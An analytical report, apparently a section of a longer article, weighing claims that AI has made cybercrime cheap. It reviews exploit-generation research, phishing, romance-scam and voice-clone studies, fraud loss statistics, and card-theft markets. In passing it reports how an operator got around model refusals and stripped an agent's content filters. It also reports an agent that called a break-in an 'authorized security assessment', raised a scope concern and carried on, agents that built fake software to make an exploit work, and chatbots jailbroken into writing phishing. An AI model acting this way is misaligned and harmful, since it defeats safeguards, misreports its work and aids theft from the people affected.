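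Kawale and Panda don't name the study behind the $3 figure, but two published results fit. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, reproduced known flaws at an average cost of $2.77. *The $3 Exploit*, a press release from the security company Quantro Security, gives a median of $2.83 for much the same task. Forkast dates the report behind it to 21 July 2026. Quantro's result is a slightly better match because its title uses the round number and it appeared two months before the Mastercard story, but Mastercard could have used the older paper or something else. Which one it used makes little difference to Bisen's argument, because both teams measured the computing cost of writing an exploit and neither tried to scam anybody.

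Another $3 figure, also a price for hacking, appeared too late to be the source. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen*, scanning with Strix cost about $3 per target in the thefts from payment processors that SOCRadar described at the end of November.

### What $2.77 buys

Ullah's team built its system, CVE-GENIE, to help defenders. Researchers need large collections of real flaws with working exploits to test security tools, and making these by hand is slow. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws, each with its own number.

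Given a catalogue entry, CVE-GENIE downloads the vulnerable version of the software and published information about the flaw. AI agents then rebuild the software and get it running on a test machine, which is often the hardest part. Other agents write an exploit, then a separate program to check that the exploit does what it should. At each stage, another AI agent reviews the work and can send it back.

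The system includes critics because the agents took shortcuts. When an agent couldn't install the real software, it sometimes built a simplified imitation, which would have been much easier to attack. In a test on 15 flaws that the full system could reproduce reliably, a version without the critics reproduced only eight, and a single agent with the same tools reproduced none. The cost of under $3 therefore depends on substantial engineering around the language model, although the team has published its code for anyone to use.

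In the paper's main example, the exploit crashes sqlparse, a component that other programs use to read database queries, by feeding it 10,000 opening brackets followed by 10,000 closing ones. A crash like that might take a website offline but doesn't give the attacker any card numbers, yet it counts as a complete success in the experiment.

For the main test, Ullah and colleagues used 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025 in software with public source code. The language models were trained on earlier data, so they could not have memorised the answers. The researchers gave the system up to three runs and set limits of $5 and 45 minutes per flaw. It reproduced 428 flaws, or 51 percent. For 231 of those, nobody had published a demonstration that the agents could copy.

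People are far more expensive. In an earlier project that the paper cites, 43 experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw. At almost any professional wage, each flaw would cost hundreds of dollars. The comparison is loose because the Linux flaws were of a particular kind, but the saving is clearly very large.

The $2.77 average probably understates the cost of a working exploit, because it seems to include failed attempts. In the team's smaller trials, successful attempts cost about $2 and failed ones averaged up to $4, and $2.77 lies between the two. If so, the team spent about $2,330 on 841 flaws and got 428 exploits, at a still very low cost of $5.44 each.

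Success also varied with the type of software. The system reproduced 163 of 224 flaws in libraries (components that other programs reuse), but only 171 of 383 in web applications, the category that includes most online shops. It reproduced one of 13 in blockchain, cryptocurrency and financial software, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the models are now old. Quantro's system produced working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 flaws, or 72 percent, with a median time of 11 minutes. Better models probably account for some of the improvement, but the two teams used different collections of flaws. Quantro's median also does not show how expensive the slowest cases were.

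Forkast points out that the $2.83 covers only the computing needed to prove that an exploit works. A real attacker also has to find a company that runs the vulnerable version, reach it over the internet, get past its other defences and find something worth taking. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* counts nearly 50,000 flaws disclosed in 2025, of which the company saw attackers actively exploiting 446, fewer than one in a hundred. Cheaper exploits may make some of the rest worth an attacker's time, but others were hard to reach, and a cheaper exploit doesn't help an attacker who can't get to the vulnerable program.

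Estimates for whole attacks are much higher. IT-Online, covering research on the cost of data breaches, reports that criminals can launch attacks "for thousands", while breaches cost their victims millions. The AI bill in Gambit's case was also in the thousands.

### Emails, conversations and voices

Testing Bisen's remark about scams would require experiments in which AI tries to deceive people. Researchers have run several, mostly on phishing, which uses messages to trick people into opening harmful links or giving up passwords.

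*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 101 volunteers in four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12 percent of recipients to click the link. Emails that a human expert tailored to each person got 54 percent to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. AI with some human help got 56 percent.

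The groups averaged only 25 people, so the margin of error on each of the higher rates is about 20 percentage points either way. The experiment was too small to show whether AI is a little better or worse than an expert. But the gap between 12 and 54 percent is too large to attribute to chance, and AI could evidently tailor the messages. A criminal who switched from generic messages to AI would get many more clicks, while one who switched from an expert to AI would get about the same number and save the expert's wages.

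A later test produced a much lower rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails despite their safety training, and sent some to 108 older volunteers. Eleven percent fell for them, about the same share as fell for the generic emails in the earlier experiment. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the result shows that the method can work on older people but not how much AI added.

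Long conversations matter more for the costliest scams. In romance baiting, a scammer spends weeks befriending or courting someone by text before suggesting a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan, Rozenfeld and colleagues (2025) had about two dozen volunteers text for a week with human operators and with a language model, without telling them which was which. The volunteers trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46 percent of the time, against 18 percent for the human operators. The study was so small that this gap amounts to roughly half a dozen people. The same team interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of such operations and concluded that 87 percent of the labour consisted of routine conversation that AI could take over. If that is even roughly right, AI could save romance scammers the most money on wages.

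Cloned voices are convincing too. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The study did not test whether a frightened parent would send money. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to a real scam, in which an AI system telephoned 240 participants and tried to extract sensitive information. About half gave some away, including people whom the researchers had warned about such calls. But the participants were playing a part and the information was invented, so they lost nothing by disclosing it.

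All these studies share that weakness. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, so they count clicks, disclosures and small favours. After a click, the victim may become suspicious, a relative may step in, or the bank may stop the payment before any money is lost. Volunteers also know they have joined a study of some kind, which may make them more wary than usual, or less wary if they trust the university. The experiments are good evidence that AI can do much of a scammer's talking, but they are a poor guide to how much more money scammers take as a result.

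They don't support a price of $3 either. At that rate, a mass scam of a million phishing emails would cost $3 million, whereas spammers have long paid a tiny fraction of a cent per email. Yet $3 would be very cheap for a week of attentive conversation. A single price for "an attack" is of little use when attempts differ so much in the work they require and the money they can bring in.

### What an attempt earns

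A simple formula puts the price of an attempt in its place. The expected profit per attempt is

p × v − c − k

where p is the chance of success, v is the value taken when an attempt succeeds, c is the cost of the attempt, and k is the average later cost, including cash-out. The average for k runs over all attempts, failed ones included. Mastercard's $3 would be part of c. The deception experiments say something about p, though mostly about the chance of a click.

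Gambit's investigation gives real figures for c. The "$25 a target" in Sela's headline comes from the operator's own records, which show a mean cost of $25.46 over 101 completed scans, with a range of $3.13 to $79.31. As @IT points out, this is the average cost of a scan, not of a breach. Many scans did not lead to a breach, and breaking in took further work by other agents.

The 101 scans in those records cost about $2,570 in total, at most about a fifth of the operator's whole AI bill. That bill had reached $7,005.71 after four weeks, and Sela estimates that about three more weeks at roughly twice the daily volume brought it to between $12,000 and $18,000. Dividing the whole bill by the 27 companies compromised in September gives $440 to $670 each, but that is too high because the money also paid for earlier break-ins. Nearly all of the known stolen cards came from two shops, and dividing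 the bill by those two alone gives $6,000 to $9,000 each.

The AI spending comes to two to three cents per card across roughly 618,000 stolen cards. Servers and the operator's time would add to this, but even a cost several times higher would be very small compared with the $800 phone a stolen card might buy.

Most stolen cards won't buy one, though. In the invented theft described earlier, an accomplice resold the phone for $550 and the holder of the mule account kept $50. Suppose one stolen card in 50 gets that far, the accomplice wants $150, and each attempted order costs $4 in labour and tools to disguise the buyer. The expected takings are then $11 per card. Paying the accomplice and the mule $200 for each success averages $4 per card, and the $4 for the order brings k to $8. The table compares this with some alternatives. All the figures are made up except the three cents.

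| Case | p × v | c | k | Expected profit per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking without AI, at ten times the cost | $11.00 | $0.30 | $8.00 | $2.70 |
| Hacking with AI | $11.00 | $0.03 | $8.00 | $2.97 |
| With AI, but banks cancel half the cards in time | $5.50 | $0.03 | $6.00 | −$0.53 |
| With AI, but accomplice and mule charge double | $11.00 | $0.03 | $12.00 | −$1.03 |

Making the hacking ten times cheaper raises the profit by only a tenth, because hacking wasn't the main expense. Cancelling half the cards turns the profit into a loss, and so does paying accomplices and mules more. Other assumptions would change the profit, but as long as c is a matter of cents and k is several dollars, reducing c further can't add much to the profit on each card.

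Romance baiting looks different. Suppose a scammer spends 40 hours on each target at $3 an hour, one target in 100 pays $10,000, and laundering takes 30 percent. On average, the scammer takes in $100 per target but spends $120 on the conversation and $30 on laundering, for a loss of $50. If a language model holds the same conversation for $5 and is just as persuasive, the scammer makes $65. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how cheap AI could matter most in crimes that used to need many hours of labour for each victim. Card theft by hacking needs less labour per victim, because a single break-in can yield hundreds of thousands of cards.

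### More cards than anyone can use

The formula describes one attempt, but cash-out can also limit how many attempts are worth making. At one success in 50, Gambit's 618,000 cards would buy about 12,000 phones. Somebody has to receive each phone, sell it and move the money. A crew with 20 accomplices who each handle ten phones a week could process 200 phones a week, using 10,000 cards. At that rate the haul would last more than a year, and banks would have cancelled many of the cards long before then. Another 600,000 cards stolen by a second AI agent would add almost nothing to the crew's income.

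The hacker could sell the surplus, as SOCRadar's operator seems to have planned. But other hackers can use the same free tools, and if they all bring more cards to market, the price of a card should fall. People who control delivery addresses and mule accounts could then charge more. In the formula, k would rise as c fell, and the gains from AI would go largely to the people who do the cash-out. Cheaper hacking could also give hackers more reason to deal with launderers. Their crimes would then overlap more because of this trade, even if AI did none of the laundering.

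Two things could loosen this limit. Some stolen property, such as the gift cards in the case that Cybernews described, needs little cash-out, so when attempts are cheap, the whole crime is nearly as cheap. AI might also lower k, for instance by helping to create the invented people who hold mule accounts. Measuring how far it has done so would require evidence from criminal markets, which experiments on exploits or phishing emails can't provide.

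### How low the barrier is

For hacking, the claim of "zero barrier-to-entry" is exaggerated but partly true. The operator SOCRadar described spent $230.03 on AI in total, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers spent just $200 using AI*, or about an eighth of a cent for each card that came with a security code. The successful break-ins relied on familiar mistakes, such as default keys, trivial database passwords and login details left in public code. Plenty of hackers could have exploited these before, but the AI tools saved the hours of looking for them.

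Gambit's operator had spent $7,000 by late August, which would keep out many would-be thieves. The operator also wasn't a beginner. Sela quotes instructions asking whether a file-upload feature would let the attackers run their own code, and telling the agent which password to test first. Another instruction corrected the position of a script on a web page. @IT adds that, in some cases, the operator picked targets from traffic rankings, removed shops that used the main e-commerce platforms and kept those with custom code, presumably because it has more undiscovered flaws. A novice could copy the tools in an afternoon but wouldn't know to select targets this way, at least without asking a chatbot the right questions.

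AI companies' safeguards are another barrier, though a low one. Sela reports that Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused the operator's requests. The refusals left the operator with a weaker model but did not stop the campaign. The operator also gave Hermes instructions for removing its own content filters. TechRadar reports that in SOCRadar's case, the agent labelled its work an "authorized security assessment", raised one concern about whether a target was in scope, and continued.

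Long before language models, anyone with an email account could try a scam. AI has made it easier to write well in a foreign language and to keep up many conversations at once, both of which used to be obstacles for some scammers. But a newcomer still needs an account for the victim to pay into and a way to empty it before the bank freezes it. Criminals can rent both, but Mastercard's $3 figure does not include those fees.

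## Loss statistics from police, payment networks and surveys

If AI has made crime as cheap as Bisen says, victims should be losing more money, and by most counts they are. But the rise began before chatbots could have caused it, and most of the recorded losses come from scams that require no hacking. The counts also omit much of the crime that does begin with hacking, because of how they are compiled.

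### How a stolen card enters the statistics

In the invented theft from the shoe shop, the cardholder gets her $800 back from the bank, so she probably won't report the theft to the police. If she is surveyed a year later, she may report a loss of $800 or no loss at all. Her bank may report the case to a trade body, and the card network has its own record of the payment. The shop may report a data breach if it finds the skimmer. Reports of suspected laundering, such as one from the mule's bank, aren't counted in loss totals.

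The best-known American figures come from complaints, which anyone can file on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 and losses of $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Card and cheque fraud made up only $283 million of those losses. British banks, which report their own cases, recorded £703.4 million of unauthorised fraud in the same year, most of it on cards, according to Payment Expert (2026). That is about three times the American figure, in a country with a fifth of the population. The FBI's figure understates American card fraud because most victims get their money back and never report it to the FBI.

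The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also collects complaints. Its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives $15.9 billion in losses from 3 million fraud reports in 2025. Investment scams account for $7.9 billion, about half. The FTC's total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes complaints from IC3.

*Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026) is testimony from the same hearing by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. At least 13 agencies work against scams, but they have no shared definition of a scam and no joint estimate of losses. IC3's form has no field for victims to mark a complaint as a scam. When the auditors asked for a total, the FBI estimated that IC3 received 589,355 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion, or about 84 percent of all losses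 reported to IC3 that year.

### A rise that began before ChatGPT

Growth in the FBI's yearly loss totals slowed, at least in percentage terms, after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It should have sped up if cheap language models were the main reason for the growth.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
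| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew almost two and a half times in the two years before ChatGPT and doubled in the three years after it. The FTC's figures follow a similar pattern, roughly tripling between 2020 and 2022 to nearly $9 billion and not quite doubling since, though they are only partly independent evidence because of the shared complaints. The two most recent yearly increases are the largest in dollars, so AI could have sustained a boom that would otherwise have faded. But the totals do show that something other than language models was enough to drive very fast growth.

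Cryptocurrency is one candidate. Complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the total, and fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes most of these investment scams to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. An operation that uses forced labor still has to house and guard its workers, but it saves less by replacing them with a language model than one that pays normal wages.

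Losses have also grown much more in size than in number. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints to the FBI rose by 27 percent while losses rose fivefold, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. The FTC attributes the growth in its own figures largely to people who lost $100,000 or more. Attacks that cost three dollars and target anyone with a phone should produce many more victims, most with modest losses. A smaller number of ruinous losses fits drawn-out scams better. AI could be saving labour in those scams too, but the complaints don't record how the scammers work.

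Trends for single crimes are less reliable than the totals. Complaints of phishing and spoofing fell by a third between 2023 and 2025, which is odd if AI has made phishing cheaper and better, though victims may notice good phishing less often. Among people over 60, however, complaints of the same crime rose seventeenfold, from 2,856 to 48,064. Some of that increase must come from a change in how people file complaints or how the FBI sorts them. Criminals may also have turned to older people, but they can't have done so on that scale while phishing as a whole declined.

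### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began labeling complaints that refer to AI. It labeled 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. There are no figures for earlier years, so nobody can yet use the label to tell whether AI-related losses are rising.

A victim who spent three months texting with a language model may never suspect it and so won't mention AI, while someone who put their savings into a fake AI trading program will mention it even if people wrote every message. Such pitches are common enough that the FTC has taken companies to court over false promises of earnings from AI. AI-labelled complaints account for a larger share of losses in copyright and counterfeiting, 38 percent, than in any other crime type. Some of those complainants may simply be angry that an AI product copied their work.

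Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-labelled losses. The FBI notes that people lost over $8 billion to investment scams in all and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This reasoning assumes that scammers often use AI. The share of complaints mentioning AI would be low if victims failed to notice it, but also if scammers seldom used it. The FBI may well be right, but it would need evidence of how often scammers use AI to show it.

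AI hardly appears in the complaints about hacking. The FBI groups five crime types as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, malware, SIM swaps (in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). AI-labelled complaints in these five categories total about $6 million in losses. Ransomware accounts for 16 of those complaints and none of the losses. But in the cases that Gambit and SOCRadar investigated, AI agents broke into shops and payment processors. A shopper cannot know that an agent copied their card number, and often the shop doesn't know either. The FBI's label therefore misses most of the AI use that investigators have documented best, and the cost of AI-assisted crime could be higher or lower than $893 million.

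### Cards and bank transfers in Britain

Britain has better figures for stolen cards because UK Finance, the banks' trade association, collects them from its members. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (UK Finance, 2026) separates unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, from authorised push payment fraud, the banks' name for scams.

Members reported £1.28 billion stolen in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, according to Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026). Unauthorised losses fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million, while losses to scams rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reports that losses to investment scams grew fastest, by 40 percent to £221.5 million.

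The number of cases rose by 11 percent to 4.06 million. About 248,000 were scams, and the remaining 3.8 million or so were unauthorised cases. The average loss was roughly £185 for an unauthorised case and £2,320 for a scam. Payment Expert equates the total to eight people defrauded every minute, but UK Finance (2026) warns that each card or account counts as a case, so someone with three stolen cards is counted three times.

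Payment Expert also says that the industry stopped £1.68 billion of attempted fraud, or 70p in every £1. That share is correct only for unauthorised fraud. If scams are included, it drops to 57p, and even that is too high, because banks don't see the scam attempts that victims ignored.

Tennant (2026), in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the growth largely to criminals' use of AI but doesn't count the cases in which they used it. A bank can record that a customer sent £2,000 to a fake investment firm, but it usually can't tell who or what wrote the messages that persuaded her.

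Payment firms in Ireland reported €179 million of fraudulent payments for 2025, 27 percent more than the year before, while the number of such payments hardly rose, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). The average fraudulent payment in Ireland therefore grew, whereas British card thieves took less per payment. If cheap AI were the main influence on fraud in both countries, the two patterns would probably be more alike.

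### More guesses, smaller losses

Visa sees payments from many countries in its own network, including both failed and successful fraud attempts. It published two threat reports in 2026. The spring report covers July to December 2025, and the November report covers January to June 2026.

The later report finds that criminals are using AI to run existing attacks faster, on a larger scale and with better aim, rather than to create entirely new categories of fraud, according to Visa's announcement as carried by Nairametrics (2026). This is close to what OpenAI said of scammers in 2025, and it fits poorly with the idea of a new, blended threat. It doesn't refute the merger claim, since old kinds of crime could still be combining more often than before. Still, Visa did not announce something new, even though it had the data and the motive to do so.

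The most informative numbers concern enumeration, in which criminals use software to guess card details. The software submits thousands of small payments with different combinations of card number, expiry date and security code, and keeps the combinations that work. In the first half of 2026, enumeration rose 35 percent from a year earlier, but fraud losses on cards found this way fell 21.4 percent.

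Together these changes mean that the loss per guess fell by about 42 percent (0.786 divided by 1.35 is 0.58). In the earlier formula for the profit on an attempt, the cost c may have dropped, but the chance of success p, or the value v of each success, dropped by more. The two trends may have a common cause. If Visa blocks more guesses, a criminal needs more of them to find one working card, so attempts go up because the attack is working less well. Visa says its operations centre blocked 200 percent more guessing transactions than in the previous six months. An ordinary script can guess numbers in bulk, so the extra attempts are also weak evidence of AI.

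Losses also fell by 16 percent in the second half of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* (2026), a summary of the spring report. Fraud involving device tokens, the numbers a phone uses in place of the real card number, fell by 9.6 percent. In complaints to the FBI, however, losses to card and cheque fraud rose 41 percent in 2025. Those figures cover only people who complained, many of them perhaps because their bank had refused a refund, and the category includes cheques and bank debits as well as cards. Visa's records are better evidence of whether the card networks are keeping up with fraud that uses stolen and guessed numbers.

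The money seems to be moving to scams. Visa (2026) identified nearly $1 billion in scam activity in the second half of 2025 and describes criminals as turning from technical break-ins to deceiving people. In the first half of 2026 the figure was over $1.4 billion, 40 percent more. Both figures are amounts that Visa's scam unit identified, not victims' losses, so they depend on how hard the unit looked. Visa compares scams with the previous six months but card guessing with the previous year. The two changes aren't directly comparable, because the second half of the year includes the Christmas shopping season.

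A shift from break-ins to persuasion would weaken the claim of overlap, because scammers who can persuade their victims don't need to hack them. But the same report contains the best statistic in support of the claim. Companies that handle payments or data on behalf of others were linked to about 56 percent of the compromised card credentials that Visa identified in the first half of 2026, and incidents at such companies rose by 62 percent on the previous half-year. This suggests that much of the card data used in fraud probably comes from hacked suppliers. Visa adds that some travel scammers make their messages believable by including customers' real reservation details, which were quite possibly obtained by hacking a hotel or booking site.

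Visa has a stake in Overwatch and also sells its own fraud protection. It benefits from reporting both rising attacks, which help sell that protection, and falling losses, which suggest that it works. The announcement gives percentages without the underlying amounts, and outsiders can't check them. The admission that AI has not produced new kinds of fraud is easier to believe, because Visa gains little by making it.

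### How billions become trillions

All these counts leave out victims who tell nobody. Several organisations try to correct for this, usually by dividing the count by the estimated share of victims who complain. The US Department of Justice estimated in 2015 that 15 percent of fraud victims report to law enforcement, as Bagdoyan notes. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing the FBI's $20.9 billion by the first share gives $139 billion, and by the second $435 billion. Both are probably too high, because people who lose large sums are more likely to complain than people who lose small ones.

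The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, 7.1 times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for cryptocurrency losses and AI-enabled fraud ($6.3 billion) are also about 7.1 times the FBI's, and both organizations' totals grew by 25.8 percent. The federation therefore seems to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same number. This may give a better idea of the scale of losses, but it adds no information about trends or AI, and it makes any error in what the FBI labels as AI-enabled fraud about seven times as large.

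The FTC's estimate of fraud losses for 2024 goes as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times what people reported. For older adults alone, it ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method, compared with $2.4 billion reported, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. That eightfold range is too wide to show a change of 20 or 30 percent from one year to the next.

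The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit with many industry members, surveys the public. Its estimate of scam losses in 42 countries appears in the press as both $422 billion and $442 billion. PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) has the lower figure in its headline and the higher one in its description. InfoHawk (2026), a startup that sells scam detection, gives $442 billion and credits the alliance's website. The figure in the PYMNTS headline is almost certainly a typing error.

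Surveys reach people who never file a complaint, but a few answers can dominate the estimated total. If a pollster surveys 1,000 people in a country of 40 million adults, each answer represents 40,000 people, so one respondent who reports losing $50,000 adds $2 billion to the national estimate. If that person misremembers, includes a bad but legal investment or types an extra zero, the estimate is badly wrong. People who forget their losses can't cancel out the error, because the lowest loss they can report is zero.

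| Estimate | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2025 | $15.9 billion | Complaints |
| FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Complaints |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | $148.2 billion | FBI complaints multiplied by about seven |
| FTC, 2024, upper end | $195.9 billion | Complaints adjusted for underreporting |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 42 countries | $442 billion | Surveys |
| Cybercrime as "third-largest economy", 2025 | $10.5 trillion | Forecast made in 2020 |

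The claim that cybercrime is the world's third-largest economy, which Garfinkle quotes Bisen as repeating and doubting, rests on a far larger figure. It goes back to Cybersecurity Ventures, a US research and publishing firm. In 2020 the firm predicted that cybercrime would do $6 trillion of damage in 2021, which it ranked behind only the economies of the United States and China, and that the damage would grow by 15 percent a year. The $10.5 trillion for 2025 that Visa and others use is that $6 trillion guess compounded over four years at that rate. It does not measure actual losses in 2025 or any effect AI had on them.

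The firm's estimate is also very hard to reconcile with the others. It equals about 9 percent of world output and is more than 20 times the alliance's figure for scams. The firm uses a much wider definition, which includes destroyed data, lost productivity, stolen designs, investigation, repairs and harm to reputation, but those costs would have to total about $10 trillion to explain the gap.

Even a perfect estimate of cybercrime damage couldn't be compared with the size of national economies, because gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of what people produce, minus the materials and services they bought in. If a scammer takes $10,000 from a pensioner, the money changes hands but output stays the same. If the bicycle retailer in Gambit's case hires a consultant to restore its deleted tables, the fee counts towards both the damage and the country's GDP. Ranking cybercrime as an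 economy would require the criminals' takings minus what they pay for servers, stolen data and other supplies, and nobody has a credible worldwide figure for that.

InfoHawk makes the same comparison using the survey estimate and ranks scams around 30th in the world, ahead of Austria, Colombia and Singapore. Austria and Singapore each produce more than $500 billion a year, so this ranking is also wrong, even if the survey estimate is accurate.

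### One crime type per complaint

Taken at face value, the FBI's breakdown counts against the claim of overlap. The FBI attributes 85 percent of 2025 losses to what it calls cyber-enabled fraud and about 2.5 percent, or $518 million, to the five hacking types. The hacking figure is certainly too low. It includes only $32 million for ransomware, because the FBI leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims state no loss at all. But no plausible correction to what victims report would make hacking losses larger than fraud losses.

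The FBI assigns each complaint exactly one crime type, even when a theft includes hacking, fraud and laundering. A table of totals therefore can't show whether the three crimes are separate or merged.

Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss to redirect a payment, cost $3.05 billion. The FBI's definition covers both criminals who hack into an email account and those who get in by deceiving someone, and the total doesn't separate them. The FBI doesn't list money laundering as a crime type, but its employment fraud category includes people who unwittingly launder money in what they believe is a real job, and its romance fraud category includes victims who launder money for a supposed partner. The statistics therefore count some money mules as fraud victims.

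Account takeover, in which a criminal gets control of someone's bank account, comes closer to showing fraud, hacking and money laundering together. The FBI counts about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses. A single case can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at many banks. Criminals get into the account, take the money and disperse it within minutes, although some got in by impersonating the bank's support staff rather than through technical skill.

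The clearest example in the FBI's report involves one bank account. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email, apparently from the title company, with false instructions to wire $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen and found that other victims had paid into it too. The account's owner was the victim of an overpayment scam, and the criminals had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account after another email compromise, and the earlier freeze allowed the banks to recall the money.

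One account connected two email compromises, a different kind of scam and an attempt to move the proceeds abroad. The people involved would appear in the annual totals under at least two crime types, with nothing to link them. The FBI doesn't mention AI in the story, and none of the steps needed it.

The FBI already asks victims where they sent their money, so it could count how many receiving accounts appear in complaints of more than one crime type. Its annual report doesn't include this count, which would measure overlap between crime types much better than sorting complaints does. If the FBI made the same count for complaints from before 2022, it could also see whether sharing accounts became more common once criminals had language models.

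## Criminal markets and the laundering of the proceeds

Many criminals rent bank accounts from a supplier, so victims of unrelated crimes can pay into the same account. This trade is a form of crime-as-a-service. Most of the public evidence about laundering comes from it, because hackers' servers rarely hold records of where the money went and victims rarely find out.

### Specialists and their fees

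*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how this division of labour arose. Hackers began selling their tools, but buyers struggled to use them without help. The sellers then found they could earn more by running the tools for customers than by selling them. Since the 2000s, separate groups have specialised in breaking into systems or in renting out hijacked computers, and much of the remaining work takes little technical skill.

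The thief in the invented shoe-shop theft could now hire a service for almost every step. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* for 2025 describes a skimmer service called AcceptCar. A hacker breaks into a shop's website, and AcceptCar installs and runs the skimmer. It takes either half the money from selling the card data or 70 percent of the data itself.

Someone other than the thief runs the shop that sells the stolen cards, and a testing service checks which cards work. Buyers may use a card to order goods or contact its owner with a scam. They can often reach the owner because 82 percent of the card records stolen online and put up for sale in 2025 came with an email address or phone number. Mule recruiters often advertise easy work from home to find people who will lend a bank account. Launderers move money through those accounts for a share of it.

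These fees suggest a way to find out how AI is changing crime. If AI let one person do every job, criminals would stop paying specialists and the markets would shrink. If it only made break-ins cheaper, the markets should grow.

### Fewer cards on sale

Recorded Future watches criminal card shops and Telegram channels, scans online shops for signs of skimmers, and keeps lists of the merchant accounts that thieves use for scams and card testing. In 2025 the card shops it watches offered 142 million stolen records, 19 percent fewer than in 2024. Criminals gave away about the same number, 26 percent more than the year before, so the total hardly changed. Free cards are a form of advertising, and a market called BidenCash regularly released large batches until the authorities closed it.

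Recorded Future attributes part of the fall in sales to police closing markets. Sales would also fall if thieves had started using the cards themselves, but the drop came before the agent campaigns of 2026. Even those campaigns would have made little difference to supply, because the roughly 618,000 cards in Gambit's case equal less than half a percent of what went on sale in 2025.

The company found more than 10,500 skimmer infections active at some point in the year, about as many as in 2024. It estimates that they likely compromised 23.4 million transactions, based on the number of infections, how long they lasted and the sites' usual visitor numbers. A map caption in the same report gives the figure as 16 million. Mastercard, which owns the company, repeats the higher figure in its summary but omits "likely".

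The count of scam merchants has a similar problem. Recorded Future identified more than 3,600 accounts that took payments for fake shops in 2025, but it gives the increase on 2024 as two and a half times in one place and more than fourfold in another. Whichever figure is right, growth may since have stopped. Recorded Future's *Purchase Scams* (2026) counts 1,800 such accounts in the first half of 2026, about the same pace as in 2025.

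Card testing looks like a large business too. Thieves abused more than 1,350 merchant accounts for it in 2025, including those of an e-commerce platform for schools and a US state court's payment system. Ninety-four percent of these accounts were new to Recorded Future's records, so testers seem to move on before anyone blocks them. Recorded Future also says that Telegram services "validated" at least 27 million card records. The key findings of its full report repeat this claim, but a later page describes the records only as exposed during attempts at validation, on channels that both generate and test card numbers. Some of the 27 million may therefore be guesses rather than stolen cards, and many probably didn't work.

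Despite these faults, the counts are good evidence that hackers supply fraudsters through a large market, which is one form of overlap between hacking and fraud. The counts don't cover where the money goes afterwards.

### Bookshops with no books

Bisen's story about bookshops with links to gambling and illegal cash concerns a method usually called transaction laundering. An illegal casino can't easily take card payments, because the acquirer (the bank or payment company that handles cards for a merchant) would refuse it. So somebody registers a bookshop, puts up a website and opens a merchant account in its name. When a gambler deposits $100, the casino sends the charge through the bookshop, and the card statement shows a purchase of books. The acquirer pays the bookshop, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to the casino.

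The charge deceives the acquirer and makes the money look legitimate, so the same payment is both fraud and laundering. This joins the two crimes more closely than any of the card-theft cases do, and it doesn't require hacking.

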